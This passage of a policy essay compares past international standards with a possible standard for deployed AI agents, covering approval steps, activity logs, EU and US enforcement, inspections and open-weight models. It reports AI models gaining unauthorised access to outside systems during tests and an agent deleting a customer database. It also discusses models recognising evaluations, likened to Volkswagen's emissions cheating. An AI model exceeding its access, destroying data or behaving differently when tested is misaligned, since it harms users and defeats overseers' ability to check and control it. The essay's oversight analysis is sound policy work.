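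The arrangement of January 2026 exempted American companies from much of the global minimum tax. EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026) explains that, for financial years starting in 2026 or later, other governments can no longer collect either kind of top-up from groups with an American parent. The stated reason is that the United States has its own minimum taxes. Weil's *OECD Inclusive Framework reaches agreement on Pillar Two side-by-side package* points out that a country can still charge American companies its own domestic top-up on profits earned there, so Bermuda can continue to collect its 15%.

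The American tax is a weaker safeguard because it pools a company's foreign profits. If an American company earns 100 in a haven that charges 5% and 100 in a country that charges 25%, it pays 30 in total, an average of 15%, and would probably owe the United States nothing more. A German company with the same subsidiaries would owe a top-up of 10 on its profits in the haven.

The haven can therefore gain from low taxes again, at least with American companies. It might still keep its domestic top-up tax, since repealing it would mean losing revenue from companies already there. The exemption also gives companies elsewhere a reason to ask for the same treatment. As of 5 January 2026, only the United States qualified, according to RSM.

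The United States got the exemption by threatening retaliation. American lawmakers had proposed a new tax aimed at foreign measures they considered unfair, including parts of the minimum tax. They dropped it in June 2025 in return for a deal with the other G7 countries (RSM, *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises*). The top-up rule could deprive a small haven of revenue, but it couldn't hurt the United States more than the other governments feared US retaliation would hurt them.

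The standard is weaker but still applies in full to multinationals based elsewhere. In *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, even Milin and Georges, who write for a group that campaigns against tax havens, prefer the compromise to abandoning the tax. Multinationals bear the compliance costs, and havens lose some of their appeal. Some countries needed up to a year to put the exemption into law, according to Bloomberg Law's *OECD Says ‘Side-by-Side’ Deal Will be Applied Jan. 1 by Nations* (2026), so its effect on where companies report their profits isn't yet clear.

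### Autonomous weapons: 13 years of talks

Under a UN convention on conventional arms, governments agreed in 2013 to discuss weapons that attack without a human decision. On 21 November 2026, they decided to start drafting rules.

Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that experts will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and that governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The UN arms convention's 128 members act by consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to them (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

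The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that it included no clear mandate for a treaty. Both reactions are reasonable. The talks had not produced a text before, but two of the strongest military powers can still insist that it not be binding.

A country that broke a common standard on autonomous weapons could gain a great deal. A drone that doesn't need a human operator can keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio link, and one operator can launch many more of them. An army that gave this up while its enemy didn't might lose a war. Breaches would also be hard to detect, because the same drone may be able to attack with or without a person's approval, depending on its software. A country that stays outside loses nothing, since no rules exist yet and nobody has proposed an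 obvious market from which to exclude it. The burden of complying would fall on the armed forces that do so, because they would have to do without the weapons.

Governments that want a treaty could write one elsewhere, as they did with landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, joined but have since left, citing the threat it poses.

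### What the standards that held have in common

| Standard | What a defector gains | How others see a breach | What an outsider loses | Who pays for compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ozone (held)** | Cheaper chemicals, though less so once substitutes exist | Air measurements, with delays and gaps | Trade in the chemicals with members | Producers and customers, with help from rich countries for poorer ones |
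| **Ships' crews (mostly held)** | Lower crew costs; registration fees for a lax country | Port inspections and crews' complaints | Time, through closer inspections, with no exemption in return | Shipowners and their customers |
| **Aviation (mostly held)** | Cheaper supervision and maintenance | American officials assess the country's regulator | New flights to the United States | Governments and airlines |
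| **American workers (mostly held)** | Lower wage costs | Employers' records, inspectors and complaints | The right to sell to other states, if it breaks the rules | Employers, customers and some Southern workers |
| **Minimum tax (weakened)** | Investment and reported profits | Public tax laws and companies' reports | Tax revenue, though much less from American companies since 2026 | Multinationals and tax havens |
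| **Autonomous weapons (no rules yet)** | Possibly a decisive military advantage | Very hard to see | Nothing | Armed forces that give up the weapons |

The four standards that held share these conditions:

1. Defecting saved much less than access to the market was worth.
2. Somebody other than the defector could see a breach, even if only some of the time.
3. Nobody could escape the standard by staying outside and still trade as before.
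4. Ports, customs officers or inspectors could act against a particular breach without first getting every government to agree.
5. The largest markets supported the standard, or at least did not fight it.

Detection was far from perfect in all these cases. Tracing the CFC-11 took years, and port inspectors miss false rest records. The standards survived partly because the other conditions were strong enough to compensate. It is less certain that anyone can see enough of what an AI agent does for this to work.

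The minimum tax is the most useful of the six for judging how much the last condition matters. It met the other four about as well as the standards that held, and its top-up rule was better designed than most of their penalties, but it weakened once the United States turned against it. The maritime convention could do without American ratification because few merchant ships fly the American flag. An international standard for AI agents would be in a very different position.

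The four successes differed in who paid. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries helped poorer ones through a fund, while in 1938 the South got a lower starting wage but no fund. But in all four, competitors in the same market had to meet the same standard, so a company that complied could recover some of the cost from its customers. A fund seems most useful when a standard needs a large country to join and losing trade would do that country little harm.

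Six cases, picked by someone who already knew how they ended, can't prove that any of these conditions caused the result. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with success and is present in each case with a probability of one half. The chance that it appears in all four successes and neither of the others is:

(½)⁶ = 1/64, or about 1.6%

Somebody comparing six histories can easily consider 20 features that might explain why some standards held and others did not. If each feature has a 1 in 64 chance of fitting all six by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (63/64)²⁰, or about 27%. The cause could also run the other way. Governments may accept inspections and trade penalties mainly for standards they expect to meet cheaply, in which case the penalties would be a sign that the problem was easy.

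Other standards fit this pattern less well. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, limits on trade with outsiders and the support of nearly every government. Syria joined in 2013, but international investigators later found that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. Its government was fighting for survival, and losing trade in chemicals was unlikely to outweigh that.

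## Can breaches by deployed AI agents be found and stopped?

Port inspectors can read a ship's wage records, and scientists can measure banned chemicals in the air. An AI agent leaves similar evidence only if somebody builds it to keep records. A minimum standard for agents would therefore have to require such records as well as limit what agents may do.

### What the standard could require

A rule on autonomy needs a way to describe how much an agent does by itself. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels based on the user's role:

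1. **Operator:** the user directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. **Collaborator:** the user and the agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any time.
3. **Consultant:** the agent leads, but asks for the user's advice and preferences.
4. **Approver:** the agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential.
5. **Observer:** the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch, but has no other control.

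Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design choice, since even a very capable agent can be built to request approval before each step. The approval rule would keep an agent at level four or below whenever it was about to delete data or spend money. However, an agent may not reliably identify which actions are consequential. A seller can instead list commands that the software blocks until a person approves them, but any list has gaps. For example, an agent that can't delete a file may still destroy its contents by overwriting them.

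A fuller standard would add logs, a stop control, incident reports and pre-release tests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what developers disclosed about 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025.

| Requirement | What a rule could ask for | What the Index found among 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval** | A person confirms each irreversible act | Three coding agents ask before sensitive operations such as file edits; four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as payments |
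| **Activity log** | A record of each action and who approved it | Ten show detailed traces of their actions |
| **Stop control** | The user can halt one task immediately | 20 document a way to pause or stop; four that act on their own document none |
| **Incident reports** | The seller tells a regulator within days | Eight had known incidents or reported security concerns |
| **Tests before release** | Somebody tests the finished agent as well as the model inside it | Four have safety documents about the agent itself; 23 show no testing by outsiders |

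Of the 240 entries on safety, 135 were blank. The safeguards may still exist, because Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents, so a regulator with the power to demand answers would learn more.

Some safeguards also depend on the customer's settings. HubSpot's agents for businesses require approval by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without it. A rule that covered only the product as sold would not cover how customers configure it.

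### What European law covers

The European Union has the strongest powers over AI developers now in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, including the risk of AI acting outside human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The powers apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, The Next Web reported.

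The office can demand documents, test a model and require a developer to reduce its risks. *Article 93* also lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to a developer that withholds information or gives misleading answers.

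Even the maximum fine may not deter a seller. Suppose the seller that gains 15 by dropping the approval rule has a turnover of 200. A 3% fine is 6, so the seller gains 9 overall even if the regulator is certain to catch the breach. With a one in four chance of detection, a 3% fine deters only breaches worth less than 0.75% of turnover. Withdrawing the product from the market is a stronger threat. If the seller earns 60 a year and 30% of that comes from the EU, it loses 18 for each year its product is off the EU market.

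According to the European Commission, the AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers where those are not sufficient. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a possible middle course, in which a company under scrutiny can offer to fix a problem and the Commission can make the offer legally binding without fining the company. That would suit a developer willing to change, though vague promises would achieve little even if they were binding.

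The office is also small for the job. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Christoph cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A company that updates its agent every week could easily make changes faster than a regulator of that size can check them.

These powers apply mainly to companies that develop models, and none of the duties requires an agent to ask before it deletes data. The EU's closest equivalent to a minimum standard for agents is the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to arrange competent human oversight, monitor the system, keep logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents. But the EU has postponed these requirements until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.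 They will also cover only certain uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, so an ordinary coding agent with access to a customer database will usually fall outside them.

The EU has, however, created several ways to complain. Anyone can report a suspected breach by a company that the AI Office supervises, people who work with AI companies can do so securely, and businesses that build on a model can report its developer through a separate channel. The ILO's experience suggests that such complaints could matter more than regular reports if the AI Office has the staff to follow them up.

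### The dispute over testing

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent these formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most powerful models. Two incidents from the summer then became the first real test of its powers. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

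OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The office's requests to developers cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

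The companies may have a good legal defence because both incidents happened during tests. The Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research reads this as exempting work done before any deployment, including internal deployment.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The defence would also be weaker if either model was already on sale or being used by staff. The Act's exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to describe a planned trial, and nobody planned for these models to reach outside systems.

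The outcome matters more for laboratories than for deployed agents. If the companies win, the EU may be unable to act on a model's dangerous escape until that model is on the market. An agent that a customer has bought is already on the market, so the exemption wouldn't protect its seller.

### What American law covers

In the United States, the main rules are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report when they release such a model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

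California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of revenue, whereas a fine at the EU's 3% rate would be $600 million. California also defines a critical incident narrowly. The definition includes a loss of control that injures or kills someone, but it would not have covered the deletion of PocketOS's database.

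New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties from 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, concerned who does the checking. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. That protection would have encouraged companies to accept inspection, but also to look for lenient certifiers. AB 1405 would have addressed part of that problem by requiring AI auditors to register with the state and giving people a way to report misconduct. Neither bill had taken effect by early December 2026.

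The states' powers could also shrink. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's rules stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. Neither state's law requires an agent to get approval before an irreversible act.

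### Why a passed test proves little

If a rule required agents to ask before deleting records, an inspector could buy an agent, give it a copy of a database and assign it a task that involves deleting records. The inspector would find a breach if the agent deleted them without asking, but a pass would show only how that version behaved with those settings.

The seller can change an agent's model, instructions or tools overnight. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy an agent may have. An outside body would test the agent before issuing one, and any change to the agent's technical specifications or surroundings could invalidate the certificate. A seller that updated its agent every week might need 52 renewals a year. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster procedure for minor updates, but someone would still have to decide which updates were minor.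 For example, adding a tool that can edit a database may take little code but greatly change what the agent can do.

An agent may also recognise that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended). This makes a good result harder to interpret, although it doesn't show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test.

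Suppose an agent deletes something without approval in one of every 1,000 tasks. An inspector would need about 3,000 test tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it happen:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If the agent never did this when it suspected a test, and it suspected 96% of tests, only 4% of the tasks would be informative, and the inspector would need about 75,000 tasks. This is the worst case, but it shows that test recognition could make testing impractical.

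Test recognition matters much less if ordinary software, rather than the model, enforces the approval step. A program that blocks every deletion until a person approves it will do so whether or not the model detects a test. An inspector can also read the program and try to bypass it. This is a strong reason for the standard to specify which commands must be blocked rather than how the model should behave. However, people can also write ordinary software that recognises a test.

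### How researchers caught Volkswagen

Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars. Regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, where a car runs through a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. The cars' software recognised the test from signals such as steering wheel position and the length of the drive. It turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road.

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, generally met the standard. The council was not looking for cheating and had expected the US models to be fairly clean.

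After the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software. California's regulators tested the updated cars and still found too much pollution. They and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then made clear they wouldn't approve the company's 2016 diesel models without an explanation. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after selling cars with the software for about seven years. The measurements exposed the problem, but the company seems to have confessed because it risked losing the next year's sales.

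An inspector could check what an AI agent does for real customers, much as a road test checks a car in real driving. The inspector could sample a company's logs and look for deletions or payments made without approval. Since a dishonest company could leave actions out, the inspector should compare the logs with records kept by someone else. If a bank's records show 1,000 payments by an agent and the agent's log shows 940 approvals, the other 60 need an explanation. The inspector could check deletions against a database provider's records in the same way.

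This works only if outsiders can tell that an agent acted. In the Index, ChatGPT Agent was the only product that signed its web requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from. Six of the 30 agents sent signals that made them look like a person using an ordinary Chrome browser. Requiring agents to identify themselves would cost less than most safety measures and would give banks and websites an identity to check.

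Approvals can also be genuine but worthless if users click without reading. Airport staff who watch X-ray screens all day can lose attention in a similar way, so some scanners occasionally insert a fake image of a weapon to check whether they notice it. A seller could likewise occasionally ask users to approve an obviously wrong action that the software wouldn't carry out. If most users approved it, the approvals in the log would be weak evidence of human control.

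Volkswagen's engineers meant to deceive the regulators, whereas a model might learn to recognise tests without anyone at its developer intending it. Punishing the developer would then do less to prevent the problem. A server-based agent is also harder to re-examine than a car, because the seller may have replaced the faulty version by the time an inspector arrives. The log should therefore record which version took each action, and the seller should keep old versions long enough for inspectors to retest them.

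### Evaluators inside the company

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. The paper draws on 25 interviews with experts, and according to its subtitle, all three may become harder. Evaluators who work inside a company can help with each, because they can see things that an inspector with an ordinary subscription can't.

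An embedded evaluator with an employee's access could check whether the version the company tested is the version it sells. The evaluator could read test results the company chose not to publish, and compare how a model acts in tests with how it acts when staff use it for normal work. A large difference would be a warning, like the gap between Volkswagen's emissions in the laboratory and on the road. The evaluator might also notice that the company had changed a model after its last safety test.

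Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators, but those at Anthropic and OpenAI work there by agreement. The value of their work therefore depends on what the companies let them see and publish, and on whether the company can dismiss them after a bad report. The evaluators might still report to a European regulator, since the AI Office's whistleblower channel is open to people who work with model developers.

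Embedded evaluators would be less useful against a breach by a customer. Before the PocketOS deletion, an evaluator at Anthropic could have studied how often the company's model ignores instructions not to delete data, but probably couldn't have seen that this customer's agent could delete the customer's backups.

### Choosing what to measure

Whoever does the checking needs a measure that different companies will accept. OpenAI has proposed perplexity for limits on how capable models may become. If a model gives the words that actually come next in a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is:

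perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If a model assigns two words probabilities of ½ and ⅛, its perplexity is the square root of 2 × 8, which is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely words. A lower score means better prediction, so a limit would bar companies from going below a certain score until they had adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This training can make a model much better at completing tasks without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a company could stay within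 the limit while its agents became far more powerful.

I think Kaplan's argument is stronger for agents, whose abilities depend heavily on reinforcement learning and the tools they can use. Perplexity may still help compare models early in training, where OpenAI's wish for a number every laboratory can calculate is reasonable. But a company that wanted its model to look less capable could make it predict the chosen text worse, so outsiders would need to keep the text secret.

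For an inspector checking an approval rule, the share of irreversible acts that lacked an approval is a more useful measure than either side's measure of capability. Two agents built on the same model have the same perplexity even if only one asks before deleting data. If an agent deleted data 10,000 times and a person approved 9,970 of them, the breach rate is 0.3%. Sellers could try to game this measure too, for instance by describing a deletion as an "update", so the standard would have to define the acts by their effects.

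### Keeping a non-compliant seller out

Once an inspector finds a breach, somebody must be able to stop the seller from continuing it. Past standards mostly held where violators risked losing access to something worth more than what they saved by cheating. An AI company depends on several things that others could withhold.

| What others could refuse | Who would refuse it | How the seller could get around it |
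|---|---|---|
| **Access to a model** | The model's developer | Switch to another developer or a downloadable model |
| **Cloud computing** | Cloud companies | Use a foreign cloud or its own servers |
| **Advanced chips** | Chipmakers, on a government's orders | Keep using old chips, or buy smuggled ones |
| **An app store listing** | Apple and Google | Sell through a website or directly to businesses |
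| **Public contracts** | Government agencies | Sell to private customers |

Cutting off an agent's access to its underlying model would probably be the fastest way to stop it. Nearly all the agents in the Index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so an agent from a smaller company might stop working within minutes. But the developers of those models also sell agents, so letting them decide which rivals comply would invite abuse. A regulator should decide whether an agent is in breach and order the cut-off.

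Cloud companies would also need an order. They can see how much computing power a customer uses, but usually not whether its agents ask before deleting something. An app store can remove a consumer product quickly, but has little control over the workflow agents that businesses buy directly. Public contracts hardly matter to some sellers, and they can also discourage restraint, as when the US Defense Department rejected Anthropic over limits the company wanted to keep.

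A government can use chip controls to regulate access to computing power abroad. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they couldn't import, so the rule depends on who uses the chips as well as where they are.

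*The Business Times* reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. That would delay its future models, but its existing models would keep working. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training a new one, so chip controls are poorly suited to stopping an agent that is already on sale.

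The rule also wasn't designed to enforce a safety standard. A Chinese company would need the same licence whether or not it adopted the approval step, so it gains nothing by complying. To use chips to enforce a minimum standard, governments would have to restore a company's access once it complied, as the United States restores trade benefits to Mexican factories that settle a labour case.

### Models that anyone can download

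A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take back the copies. The AI Act lets the Commission ask for a recall, but a recall can't remove a copy from a private server. Users can retrain their copies to weaken the safeguards. They don't need an app store or an account with the developer to run them, and they may not need a cloud company if the model is small enough to run on their own machines. A regulator can fine the developer, but collecting the fine will be difficult if the developer has no staff or sales in the regulator's territory.

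Seven of the 30 agents in the Index also have public code for their agent framework, the software that connects a model to its tools. Anyone who can edit this code can remove an approval step.

But a downloaded model still has to run somewhere, and a business that uses one has an address, bank accounts and assets it could lose. The approval step is usually part of the software around the model, so the business can add one even if the model's developer didn't. A law could require every business that lets an agent spend money or delete data to keep the approval step on, store the logs and report serious accidents, whichever model it uses. Article 26 already takes this approach for high-risk AI, and a country could apply a simpler version to ordinary agents.

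The main difficulty is the number of businesses. Suppose 10,000 companies use such agents and inspectors can visit 200 a year, so each company has a 2% chance of a visit. If a company saves €10,000 a year by turning the approval step off, the fine must exceed:

€10,000 ÷ 0.02 = €500,000

A fine that large could bankrupt a small company. If complaints from staff and customers raised the chance of detection to 10%, a fine just above €100,000 would be enough to deter a breach. Regulators could also require the makers of popular agent software to leave the approval step on by default and to record when a customer turns it off. This could reduce breaches because most small businesses will keep the default settings.

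Duties on businesses work well against accidents like a deleted customer database or a mistaken payment. They do much less against a criminal who downloads a model to attack someone else, because that person won't keep logs or respond to a regulator. The last good opportunity to enforce a standard against this kind of misuse is before the developer publishes the weights. Testing before release therefore matters more for a downloadable model than for one its developer can still change or switch off.
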